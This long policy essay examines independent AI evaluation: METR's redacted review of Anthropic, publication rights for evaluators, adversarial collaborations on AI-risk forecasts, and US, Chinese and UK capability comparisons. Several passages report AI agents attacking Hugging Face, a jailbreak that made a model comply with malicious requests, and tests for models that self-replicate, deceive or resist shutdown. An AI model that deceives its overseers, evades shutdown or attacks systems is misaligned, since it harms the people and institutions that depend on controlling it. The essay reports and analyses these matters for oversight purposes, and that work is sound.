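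Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate. METR hardly differed with the company on that estimate, but they disagreed about what followed from it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could show the public how close the estimate was to that threshold only because it had access to the private report and the right to publish.

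Access to unreleased models also mattered. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That estimate draws on models Anthropic was using internally. Zvi points out that with the public models alone, someone could still have argued that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. The 2025 exchange and the draft agreement of 2026 would both have left a tester with the same uncertainty.

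The public still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and lists what they could and could not discuss. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's own staff did not fully agree with one another. A reader who doubts the conclusion cannot know whether a different team would have interpreted the hidden evidence differently.

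McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would make the risk worse. Cotra (2026) had argued the opposite in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She wrote that the study of how AI might escape human control has no settled methods, so an evaluator cannot verify a company's claim the way an accountant checks a figure, and other researchers need to see the evidence to develop standards.

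Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different material. A training technique that would save a competitor six months is worth hiding. It is harder to see how a rival could use a count of failed safety tests, or a rough range for how much faster research has become. McCandlish's defence also weakens over time, because rivals tend to discover the same techniques. A contract could therefore give each redaction an expiry date.

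### Terms that let a disagreement reach the public

A veto over publication distorts the public record even if the developer uses it sparingly. In a hypothetical example, evaluators carry out 100 assessments and find a serious problem in 30. Developers with a veto allow publication of 12 of those 30 reports and 63 of the 70 favourable ones. Of the 75 published reports, 12 (16%) describe a serious problem, about half the true rate. Of the 25 unpublished reports, 18 (72%) describe one.

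Silence would be a strong warning in that case, but only to people who knew about the assessment. The parties should therefore announce each assessment when it begins, stating the question it addresses and when the report is due. This would be almost no burden on the developer, and it would help even where the developer keeps the right of approval, as Anthropic does with SecureBio.

The evaluator also needs the right to publish by that date without the developer's approval. The developer can have a short period, perhaps ten working days, to point out factual errors and propose redactions in categories listed in the contract. The evaluator should decide whether to accept a correction, and should print the developer's reply if they still disagree. If the developer removes something, the evaluator should be able to tell readers what kind of evidence it was and which conclusions depended on it.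 METR had the right to do this in November, and without it readers might have mistaken a heavily redacted report for one based on little evidence.

Redactions can hide a disagreement if the evidence and the conclusion are both secret. For such cases the contract should name a second reader, such as a government institute or another evaluator, who sees the full text and publishes a short opinion on whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The two readers should write their opinions separately. This would not satisfy Cotra, since other researchers still couldn't learn from the evidence, but it would show whether another reader interprets the evidence the same way METR does.

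Developers are right to worry about leaks, because every additional organisation that holds their secrets gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. In the May incident, they tried and failed to get internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

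Most of that risk comes from where the data is stored, so developers can reduce it without changing the evaluator's report. If the evidence stays on company computers, as Anthropic arranges with METR's team, a break-in at METR would expose less. Having company staff watch the evaluators is a worse solution, because employees may not speak freely about problems in front of colleagues. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews. A ban on working at two companies would also have a drawback if it covered whole organisations, since an evaluator who sees both companies can notice when one is doing something unusually risky. METR's agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that neither company insisted on a ban that broad.

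Evaluators depend on developers more for access than for money. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free use of their models. Anthropic wants its evaluators to have no financial or operational dependence on it, but nobody can evaluate a closed model from the inside unless the developer grants access. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in September that asked for protection from retaliation along with control over findings. A contract can provide some of this by fixing the length of access in advance and letting the developer end it early only for a security breach.

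UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Unlike banks, which cannot choose or dismiss their inspectors, Anthropic and OpenAI chose theirs and can decline to renew the agreements when they expire.

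## Agreeing in advance on what would change minds

METR's agreement with Anthropic let the public see that the two disagreed about a warning threshold, but it did not commit either side to a result that would end the dispute. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents commit to such a result before they run the test.

### How the method works

Daniel Kahneman promoted the method after years of unproductive exchanges with critics. His dispute with Ralph Hertwig was about a well-known error. After reading about an outspoken woman named Linda, many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Hertwig suspected that when the question asked about "bank tellers and feminists", some people counted everyone in either group. He proposed two clearer wordings, "and are" and "who are". Kahneman agreed with his prediction for one but not the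 other, which gave them a disagreement to test.

The opponents begin by describing each other's position in terms the other accepts. Each then predicts the result of a test that could distinguish between the positions, and they write down how they will interpret every outcome, including a mixed one. A neutral person oversees the work, and everyone commits to publishing the results, whatever they are.

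*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed 87 participants in adversarial collaborations about their experience. Of the 29 who replied, from 13 projects, about 34% had changed their beliefs, 24% had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One said of people's minds, "They just open them a little wider." Another team found that one of its own analytical choices had partly caused the conflict it set out to resolve.

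Most respondents found these projects harder than ordinary ones but thought the quality was higher. The survey probably makes the method look better than it is, because everyone who replied had finished their project or was close to finishing.

### Agreed predictions about consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium's comparison of two theories of consciousness, published in *Nature* in April 2025, followed most of these rules. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with a central role for the prefrontal cortex. Integrated information theory places consciousness mainly in a densely connected region at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories worked with neutral researchers to register in advance the design, the rival predictions and how the results would be interpreted. The researchers recorded brain activity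 in 256 people as they looked at images for different lengths of time.

Some of each theory's predictions held and others failed. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible, but the researchers did not find this. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity when the image disappeared, but this was mostly absent. The prefrontal cortex also carried less information about some features of the images than workspace theory implied.

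The results did not end the dispute, and both theories still have defenders. In September 2023, a few months after the consortium presented its first findings, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. A supporter of the workspace theory can argue, for example, that viewers may not have noticed the image disappear, in which case the experiment did not test the theory's central claim.

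*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on a separate adversarial collaboration called INTREPID, explains why a theory's supporters can still discount a failed prediction on a test they agreed to. An experiment may test one theory directly while a rival needs extra assumptions to predict anything at all. The rival's supporters then have little confidence in their own prediction, so its failure gives them little reason to doubt their theory. Researchers looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can also end up with one that is peripheral to all of them.

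AI evaluators could have the same problem. A team that thinks a model is dangerous because it can plan long attacks might accept a test of short hacking tasks, since both sides can predict the score, and then dismiss a low score. Each party should therefore say how confident it is in its prediction and how much it would change its main estimate if the prediction failed, because a test that wouldn't change that estimate at all is the wrong one to agree to.

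### The tournament of 2022 and the collaboration of 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, applied a version of the method to the risk that AI will destroy humanity. It began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events over months or a few years. They worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments.

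The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. The two groups were often closer on near-term AI progress. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

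Some readers thought the superforecasters had never engaged properly with the arguments for AI risk. The institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive study, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The researchers recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the chance of extinction below 1% and explained their forecasts well. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and expected each of them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned participants.

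Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. They argued on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks. On the calls, each summarised the other's view and both looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists.

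Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The remaining disagreement does not seem to come from misunderstanding. In a final survey, each side's list of the other's best arguments largely matched the other side's own list. The sceptics thought killing everyone would be very difficult and would require many things to go wrong, while the concerned group thought survival would require many things to go right, including solving a technical problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

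### How much the gap shrank

In percentage points, the gap between the medians fell from 24.9 to 19.9, or by a fifth. That measure gives almost no weight to a change from 0.10% to 0.12%, although it makes the sceptics' estimate a fifth higher. Log-odds treat small probabilities more evenly. For a probability *p*,

log-odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

Before the study, the median sceptic's log-odds were −6.91 and the median concerned participant's were −1.10. Afterwards they were −6.72 and −1.39, so the gap fell from 5.81 to 5.34, or by 8%.

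| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between medians, percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | −20% |
| Gap between medians, log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | −8% |
| Gap between averages, percentage points | 27.9 | 23.3 | −16% |
| Gap between averages, log-odds | 4.29 | 4.21 | −2% |

The better measure depends on the purpose. A government that spends in proportion to the probability of a disaster should use percentage points. Log-odds show how much evidence it would take to close the gap between the parties, because a given piece of evidence adds the same amount to anyone's log-odds, wherever they start. With a gap of 5.34, the median sceptic would need evidence about 208 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not to reach 20%. Before the study, the figure was 333.

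The discussions probably contributed little even to this modest narrowing. The same person held the concerned group's median position before and after, so the fall from 25% to 20% reflects one participant's change of mind. That participant attributed it to people having responded to AI risk more seriously than expected in recent months. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were starting to pay attention. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six gave similar reasons.

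Estimates also varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. By the end, the sceptics' estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2% and the concerned participants' from 2.4% to 55%. The highest estimate among the sceptics was much closer to the lowest estimate among the concerned participants than to those of most other sceptics.

### How to score a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. The institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers worked out the estimate for the case where it did not happen from the rule that

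P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if no event)

The rule limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise it to 1%. One sceptic noticed this partway through. They saw a 50% chance of revising their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, so they concluded that the forecast was already too low and multiplied it by ten.

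A good crux is one that the researchers expect to bring two people's views closer. In their worked example, the crux for a sceptic and a concerned participant (pseudonyms Blake and Yael) is whether METR, or a similar organisation, finds by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down.

| | Chance of the finding | Catastrophe, now | If found | If not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
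| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

The gap would widen after a positive finding and narrow after a negative one. To weigh these outcomes, the researchers need a single probability for the finding, so they take the square root of the product of the two people's odds. Blake's odds are 0.176 and Yael's are 0.460, which gives combined odds of 0.285, or a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then

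0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

The finding should therefore close about one point of the 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues give a slightly larger reduction, 5.35% or 1.2 points, because they measure disagreement with logarithmic scores. They ask how much each person's expected score would improve by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right, and add the two gains. For estimates *a* and *b* this simplifies to

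disagreement = (a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b)

Disagreement here is the gap in points multiplied by the gap in log-odds. With base-10 logarithms, Blake and Yael's disagreement falls from 0.493 to an expected 0.466, which is the published 5.35% reduction. The 1.2 points are that percentage of the original gap in points.

How much the gap is expected to narrow depends on whose probability of a positive finding the researchers use. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as now. With Blake's 15%, it is 20.9. Yael has already allowed for the possibility that METR will find nothing, so on average she expects her estimate to stay the same. Blake thinks that outcome is more likely than she does and expects her estimate to fall. If they had agreed on the chance of a positive finding, neither would have expected the gap in points to shrink.

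The most useful cruxes are therefore events that the parties would interpret in the same way but give very different probabilities. In the researchers' ideal example, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused an economic boom by 2030 and less than 1% if it did not. They disagree only about whether the boom will happen, so by 2030 they will almost agree about extinction.

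### Which cruxes mattered

No question in the study came close to that ideal. The table gives the median answers to some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so a row does not show any one person's answers.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned / sceptics | Concerned estimate if yes / no | Sceptics' estimate if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar body finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
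| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
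| AI can reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% / 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group would have been greatly reassured if the alignment researchers had become less worried. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not have changed their views at all, so on average the study's researchers expected its answer to drive the groups further apart. AI evaluators can face a similar problem if one side nominates all the experts who judge a test.

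The mathematics and coding questions suggest that better capability tests may not settle arguments about risk. The sceptics thought both achievements were more likely than the concerned group did, but neither would have changed their estimates of the risk much. They doubted that a capable AI would want to harm people or could kill everyone, and a coding score cannot resolve either doubt.

Some events failed as cruxes because participants disagreed about what those events would mean. Ten of the 22 participants thought that growth of more than 15% in the world economy in a single year by 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that AI powerful enough to cause such growth would be dangerous, while others reasoned that people must have learned to control it. Participants within each of the two camps were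 split on this question.

Answers could also depend on how long people thought about a question. When participants had ten minutes to consider two escalating disasters caused by AI, the median concerned participant's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose to 37% if the disasters happened. When they had about an hour, it fell to 17%, perhaps because they decided that early disasters would provoke a strong response. A commissioner who asks parties for conditional estimates should give them time and ask twice.

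### The METR question in December 2026

The question about METR was the strongest crux for bringing the groups together. In its short or long form, it was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration of the abilities seriously. The concerned group expected the abilities to appear and would be reassured if they didn't.

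On this crux, which finding would narrow the disagreement more depends on which of the two measures is used. Using the medians in the table, a positive finding would narrow the gap by only 0.9 percentage points, but it would cut the gap in log-odds by 40%, from 5.81 to 3.50, because the sceptics' estimate would rise tenfold. A negative finding would narrow the gap by 2.2 points but cut the gap in log-odds by only 2%. A positive finding is unlikely, but it matters more to anyone interested mainly in what would change sceptics' minds.

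A positive answer requires METR or a comparable project to conclude that leading models can do three things: make detailed, workable plans to duplicate themselves without direct human help, obtain the resources they need, and resist being turned off when running outside a controlled environment. The evaluators must have seen these abilities in real conditions or a close simulation, and they decide what counts as effective.

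No evaluator appears to have announced such a conclusion by December 2026. The strongest evidence for it is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which METR investigated. But a break-in alone does not show that agents could copy themselves, keep paying for computing power and survive a determined attempt to remove them. The deadline is four years away, so the lack of a finding is only weak evidence for the sceptics.

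The wording could cause trouble before then. An AI might count as evading deactivation if it rents servers from several companies and starts a new copy whenever one is shut down, or if it hides inside a well-guarded data centre, which would be much harder. One sceptic objected that a model could meet all three conditions "only barely" and that a positive finding would prompt people to strengthen their defences. Some concerned participants also said they would worry less after a positive finding, because it would mean evaluators had caught the problem in time.

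It is also unclear whether either group has changed its estimates, because the institute does not appear to have published new forecasts from the 22 participants. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, appeared in *Risk Analysis* more than two years after the study ended, but it covers the same collaboration. A short survey of the original participants would cost little and would show whether the events of 2026 changed their estimates as they had predicted. The researchers could also ask the sceptics whether they now think a positive finding is more likely than 1%.

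The choice of judges is another weakness. If people disagree about whether an organisation's goals are similar enough to METR's, researchers at Open Philanthropy or a similar group will decide. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants, so a sceptic who loses a close decision could reasonably complain that the other side's allies made it. These ties do not make the judges unfair, and for the question of whether AI caused a catastrophe, the plan was to draw half the panel from researchers who work on global health.

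### Why forecasts about biology were closer

Experts in the 2022 tournament gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every extinction risk, but the gap was much larger for AI than for biological threats. Estimates about biology can also move together, as forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 did after the laboratory trial with novices.

The AI study does not support a simple rule that people agree more about the near future, so the nearer date, 2028 rather than 2100, may not explain the result. The groups disagreed sharply about whether some events would happen by 2030, and they came closest to agreeing when they looked a thousand years ahead. The institute asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe drop in well-being.

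| When one of the bad outcomes first occurs | Concerned median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The groups roughly agreed about whether something terrible would happen but disagreed about when. Both also thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics). Yet the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this only by 2450. A question that ends in 2100 therefore falls between the two dates, where the groups' timelines differ most.

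One clear advantage of a nearer date is that people learn the answer. The biology forecasters could compare their predictions with a completed trial, but nobody in the AI study had a comparable result to react to.

Clearer measures might also explain the difference, since "a large outbreak in 2028" is easier to check than a collapse lasting a million years. The questions due by 2030 allow a rough test of this, because they share a deadline but vary in how easy they are to judge.

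| Event by 2030 | Concerned median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict between China and Taiwan | 30% | 25% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% |
| Technology and communications firms make up over 70% of the S&P 500 share index | 20% | 1% |
| US government requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 10% |

The concerned group's odds on the share index question were about 25 times the sceptics', even though anyone can look up the composition of an index. A clear measure lets people settle a disagreement later, but it does not make them agree beforehand.

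Different starting beliefs explain more. The institute chose the participants in the 2023 study because they disagreed, so a large gap was inevitable. The tournament did not select people that way, and its experts' odds of extinction from AI were about 8 times the superforecasters', compared with a ratio of 333 between the two groups in the 2023 study. But selection cannot be the whole explanation, because people in the tournament also disagreed more about AI than about biology, even though both forecasts were about extinction by 2100.

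The remaining difference may come from the history people can draw on. Forecasters can estimate biological risks partly from past outbreaks and laboratory accidents. For AI, the sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. Neither group has a record it can use to judge which comparison is right. This explanation fits the evidence, but testing it properly would require asking the same people AI and biology questions with matching dates and measures, then giving them an equally informative result for each.

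### Applying the method to a capability test

A dispute about what a model can do now is a much better subject for an adversarial collaboration than a dispute about 2100, since a test can provide an answer in weeks. Take the two teams that put the chance of a model breaking into a certain kind of network at 20% and 70%. If they suspect that the harness explains the difference, they can agree to run ten attempts on a similar test network with a better one. Before the test, each team writes down its estimates:

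| | Chance of at least one success | Estimate after a success | Estimate after ten failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team | 10% | 65% | 15% |
| Second team | 80% | 80% | 30% |

These figures are consistent, because 0.1 × 65% + 0.9 × 15% = 20% and 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%. Either result will shrink the gap between the teams from 50 points to 15. The test is a good crux because the teams expect different results but largely agree on what each would mean.

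If both teams had put the chance of success at 50%, neither could have expected the test to bring their views closer. The test might still be worth running to find out what the model can do, but the commissioner should not pay for it in the hope of agreement.

The neutral party should check these sums before the test and send back any that do not add up. It should also ask what each team would conclude from an awkward outcome, such as a success that relied on a fault in the test network. The teams can agree much more easily to repair the fault and repeat the test before they know which team it helped. After the test, they should publish their new estimates next to the ones they promised. A team that said it would move to 65% but stops at 25% may have a good reason, and it should explain that reason.

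## Evaluating models across rival states

An adversarial collaboration needs a neutral person both sides trust and a promise to publish the results, whatever they are. The United States and China have neither for AI. Evaluators in each country test the other's models separately, and the two governments have only begun to talk about exchanging methods.

American evaluators can test Chinese models more easily than Chinese evaluators can test American ones. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and test them without the Chinese government's permission. Most of the leading American models are closed, so Chinese evaluators depend on the access that developers allow.

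### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results. Three of CAISI's reports cover general abilities.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| American comparison models | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 |
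| Tests | 19 benchmarks, including security and censorship | Eight capability benchmarks and a censorship test | Nine capability benchmarks |
| Main finding | DeepSeek trails in performance, cost, security and adoption | Best Chinese model so far, but behind the American leaders | About eight months behind the frontier |

When CAISI released the first report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American AI "dominates", with DeepSeek "trailing far behind". The scores support his claim on hacking but not on science or mathematics. The table gives some of the percentages CAISI published in December.

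| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

DeepSeek V3.1 beat Opus 4 in science and mathematics, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored highest of all on one of the two mathematics tests. The first report also mixed capability with other matters, such as safeguards. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. This result shows a serious weakness in the model's safeguards but does not measure its capability.

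The May 2026 report is more careful. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to check that it was running the model properly. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about which tests to count.

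| Test | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46% | 32% | −14 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 79% | 74% | −5 |
| PortBench (coding, private) | 60% | 44% | −16 |
| FrontierScience | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91% | 90% | −1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 63% | 46% | −17 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% | +5 |
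| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95% | 96% | +1 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 94% | 96% | +2 |

V4 Pro kept up in science and mathematics but did much worse on the two tests that are not public. DeepSeek may have trained on material that resembles the public tests, or the private tests may measure skills at which V4 Pro is weaker. The second explanation seems at least partly right, because V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking test, which CAISI built from challenges on a university's training platform.

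To combine the tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

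A single ability score hides the pattern in the table and depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI gave its five subjects equal weight, so one set of abstract puzzles counts as much as three mathematics tests together. In a plain average of the scores, V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 7.7 points if each subject counts equally, and by 4.8 if each test does. Neither choice is wrong, but a Chinese official could fairly ask why CAISI chose the weighting that makes the gap larger.

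Critics could also complain that CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only part of the test, and that nobody in China can inspect PortBench. All the models ran in the same general-purpose agent software with the same budgets, which is fair for a comparison but may not show the best that V4 Pro can do. However, CAISI also reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American model on five of seven tests, which a centre that only wanted to flatter American companies would have had no reason to publish.

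### A Chinese laboratory tests American models

In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published its own assessment of 18 models, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Nine of the models came from American companies, eight from Chinese companies and one from France's Mistral. The assessment covers seven risks: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between agents. For each risk except collusion, the laboratory placed models in a green, yellow or red zone. Under the framework, models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards, and development or release of models in the red zone should be suspended.

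No model reached a red zone, and all stayed in the green zone for hacking and AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and some reasoning models were also in the yellow zone for self-replication and deception. The laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

That last conclusion resembles those of the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI, which took precautions with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 that year because they could not rule out biological risks either. But the Shanghai laboratory tested neither model, and its yellow line differs from both companies' thresholds. The laboratory also left out OpenAI's o3, which was available before testing ended on 10 July, so its reassuring results on hacking do not cover the strongest models of the time. This loose resemblance does not show that Chinese and American testers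 would give the same model the same score.

The Shanghai laboratory and CAISI both published scores for DeepSeek's R1-0528, and CAISI's were higher on two benchmarks. On GPQA, the laboratory got 69.7% and CAISI got 81.3%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, they got 83.6% and 89.0% respectively. The laboratory used GPQA's 198-question "Diamond" set. If CAISI did too, the standard error of the difference is at most about 4.4 points, so the 11.6-point gap on GPQA is unlikely to be due to chance.

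National bias cannot easily explain this, because the Chinese laboratory gave the Chinese model the lower score. The test settings are a likelier cause. The laboratory used the default configuration of a Chinese test platform and took some results from an existing leaderboard. It also reported exactly 69.7% for DeepSeek-V3-0324, which lacks R1's extended reasoning. R1 should outperform it on hard science questions, so the laboratory may not have brought out R1's full ability.

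The two countries already use some of the same testing tools. The Shanghai laboratory and CAISI, in its test of V4 Pro, both used Inspect, open-source testing software that UK AISI developed. That makes an exchange easier, though a fault in Inspect could affect both countries' evaluations.

Version 1.5 of the laboratory's report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), adds harder hacking scenarios but covers only five of the seven risks. It leaves out biological and chemical weapons, where a second assessment from China would be especially useful.

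### How far behind?

Officials often ask how many months behind the frontier China or open-weight models are. Estimates for the two models below range from about two months to about eight. Both models are Chinese and open-weight, so these estimates cannot show whether a closed Chinese model would trail by less.

| Tester | Model | Tests | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, as CAISI reads its figures | V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
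| CAISI | V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five subjects | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | Simulated company network | More than 7 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated company network | Just under 7 months |

The British figures come from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On short tasks, GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated network, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was released three months before Opus 4.6. UK AISI tested the same model in both cases, so the extra three months come from the scope of the test. A long attack requires planning and persistence as well as hacking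 skill, and UK AISI could not tell which of these GLM-5.2 lacked when it stalled.

UK AISI's headline estimate of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. V4 Pro got less far through the network than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier.

Scope probably doesn't explain why CAISI estimated V4 Pro's lag at eight months and UK AISI estimated it at five. CAISI tested five subjects and UK AISI tested only hacking, but hacking was one of V4 Pro's weaker subjects in CAISI's tests, where it scored no better than GPT-5.4 mini. If CAISI had reported a lag for hacking alone, it would probably not have been much shorter than eight months.

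Differences in method therefore probably explain some of the gap. UK AISI allowed five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens on each task, while CAISI set a budget of one million weighted tokens. The two also used different tasks. They could measure the effect of each difference by running V4 Pro on some of each other's tasks under both budgets.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag at about four months, while CAISI estimated it at about eight. The two estimates may not conflict, since they may cover different models and tests.

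Months are also an awkward unit because they measure time, not ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. An open-weight model that matches February's frontier in June is four months behind, but after jumps like those, the gap in ability may be much larger than a four-month gap was a year earlier. Defenders can reasonably use months, since they want to know how long they have before attackers get today's best abilities without safeguards. Scores are better for comparing two countries' current strength.

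UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. In ten attempts at the attack "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack once, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. On 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code, while the best models did so on 20.

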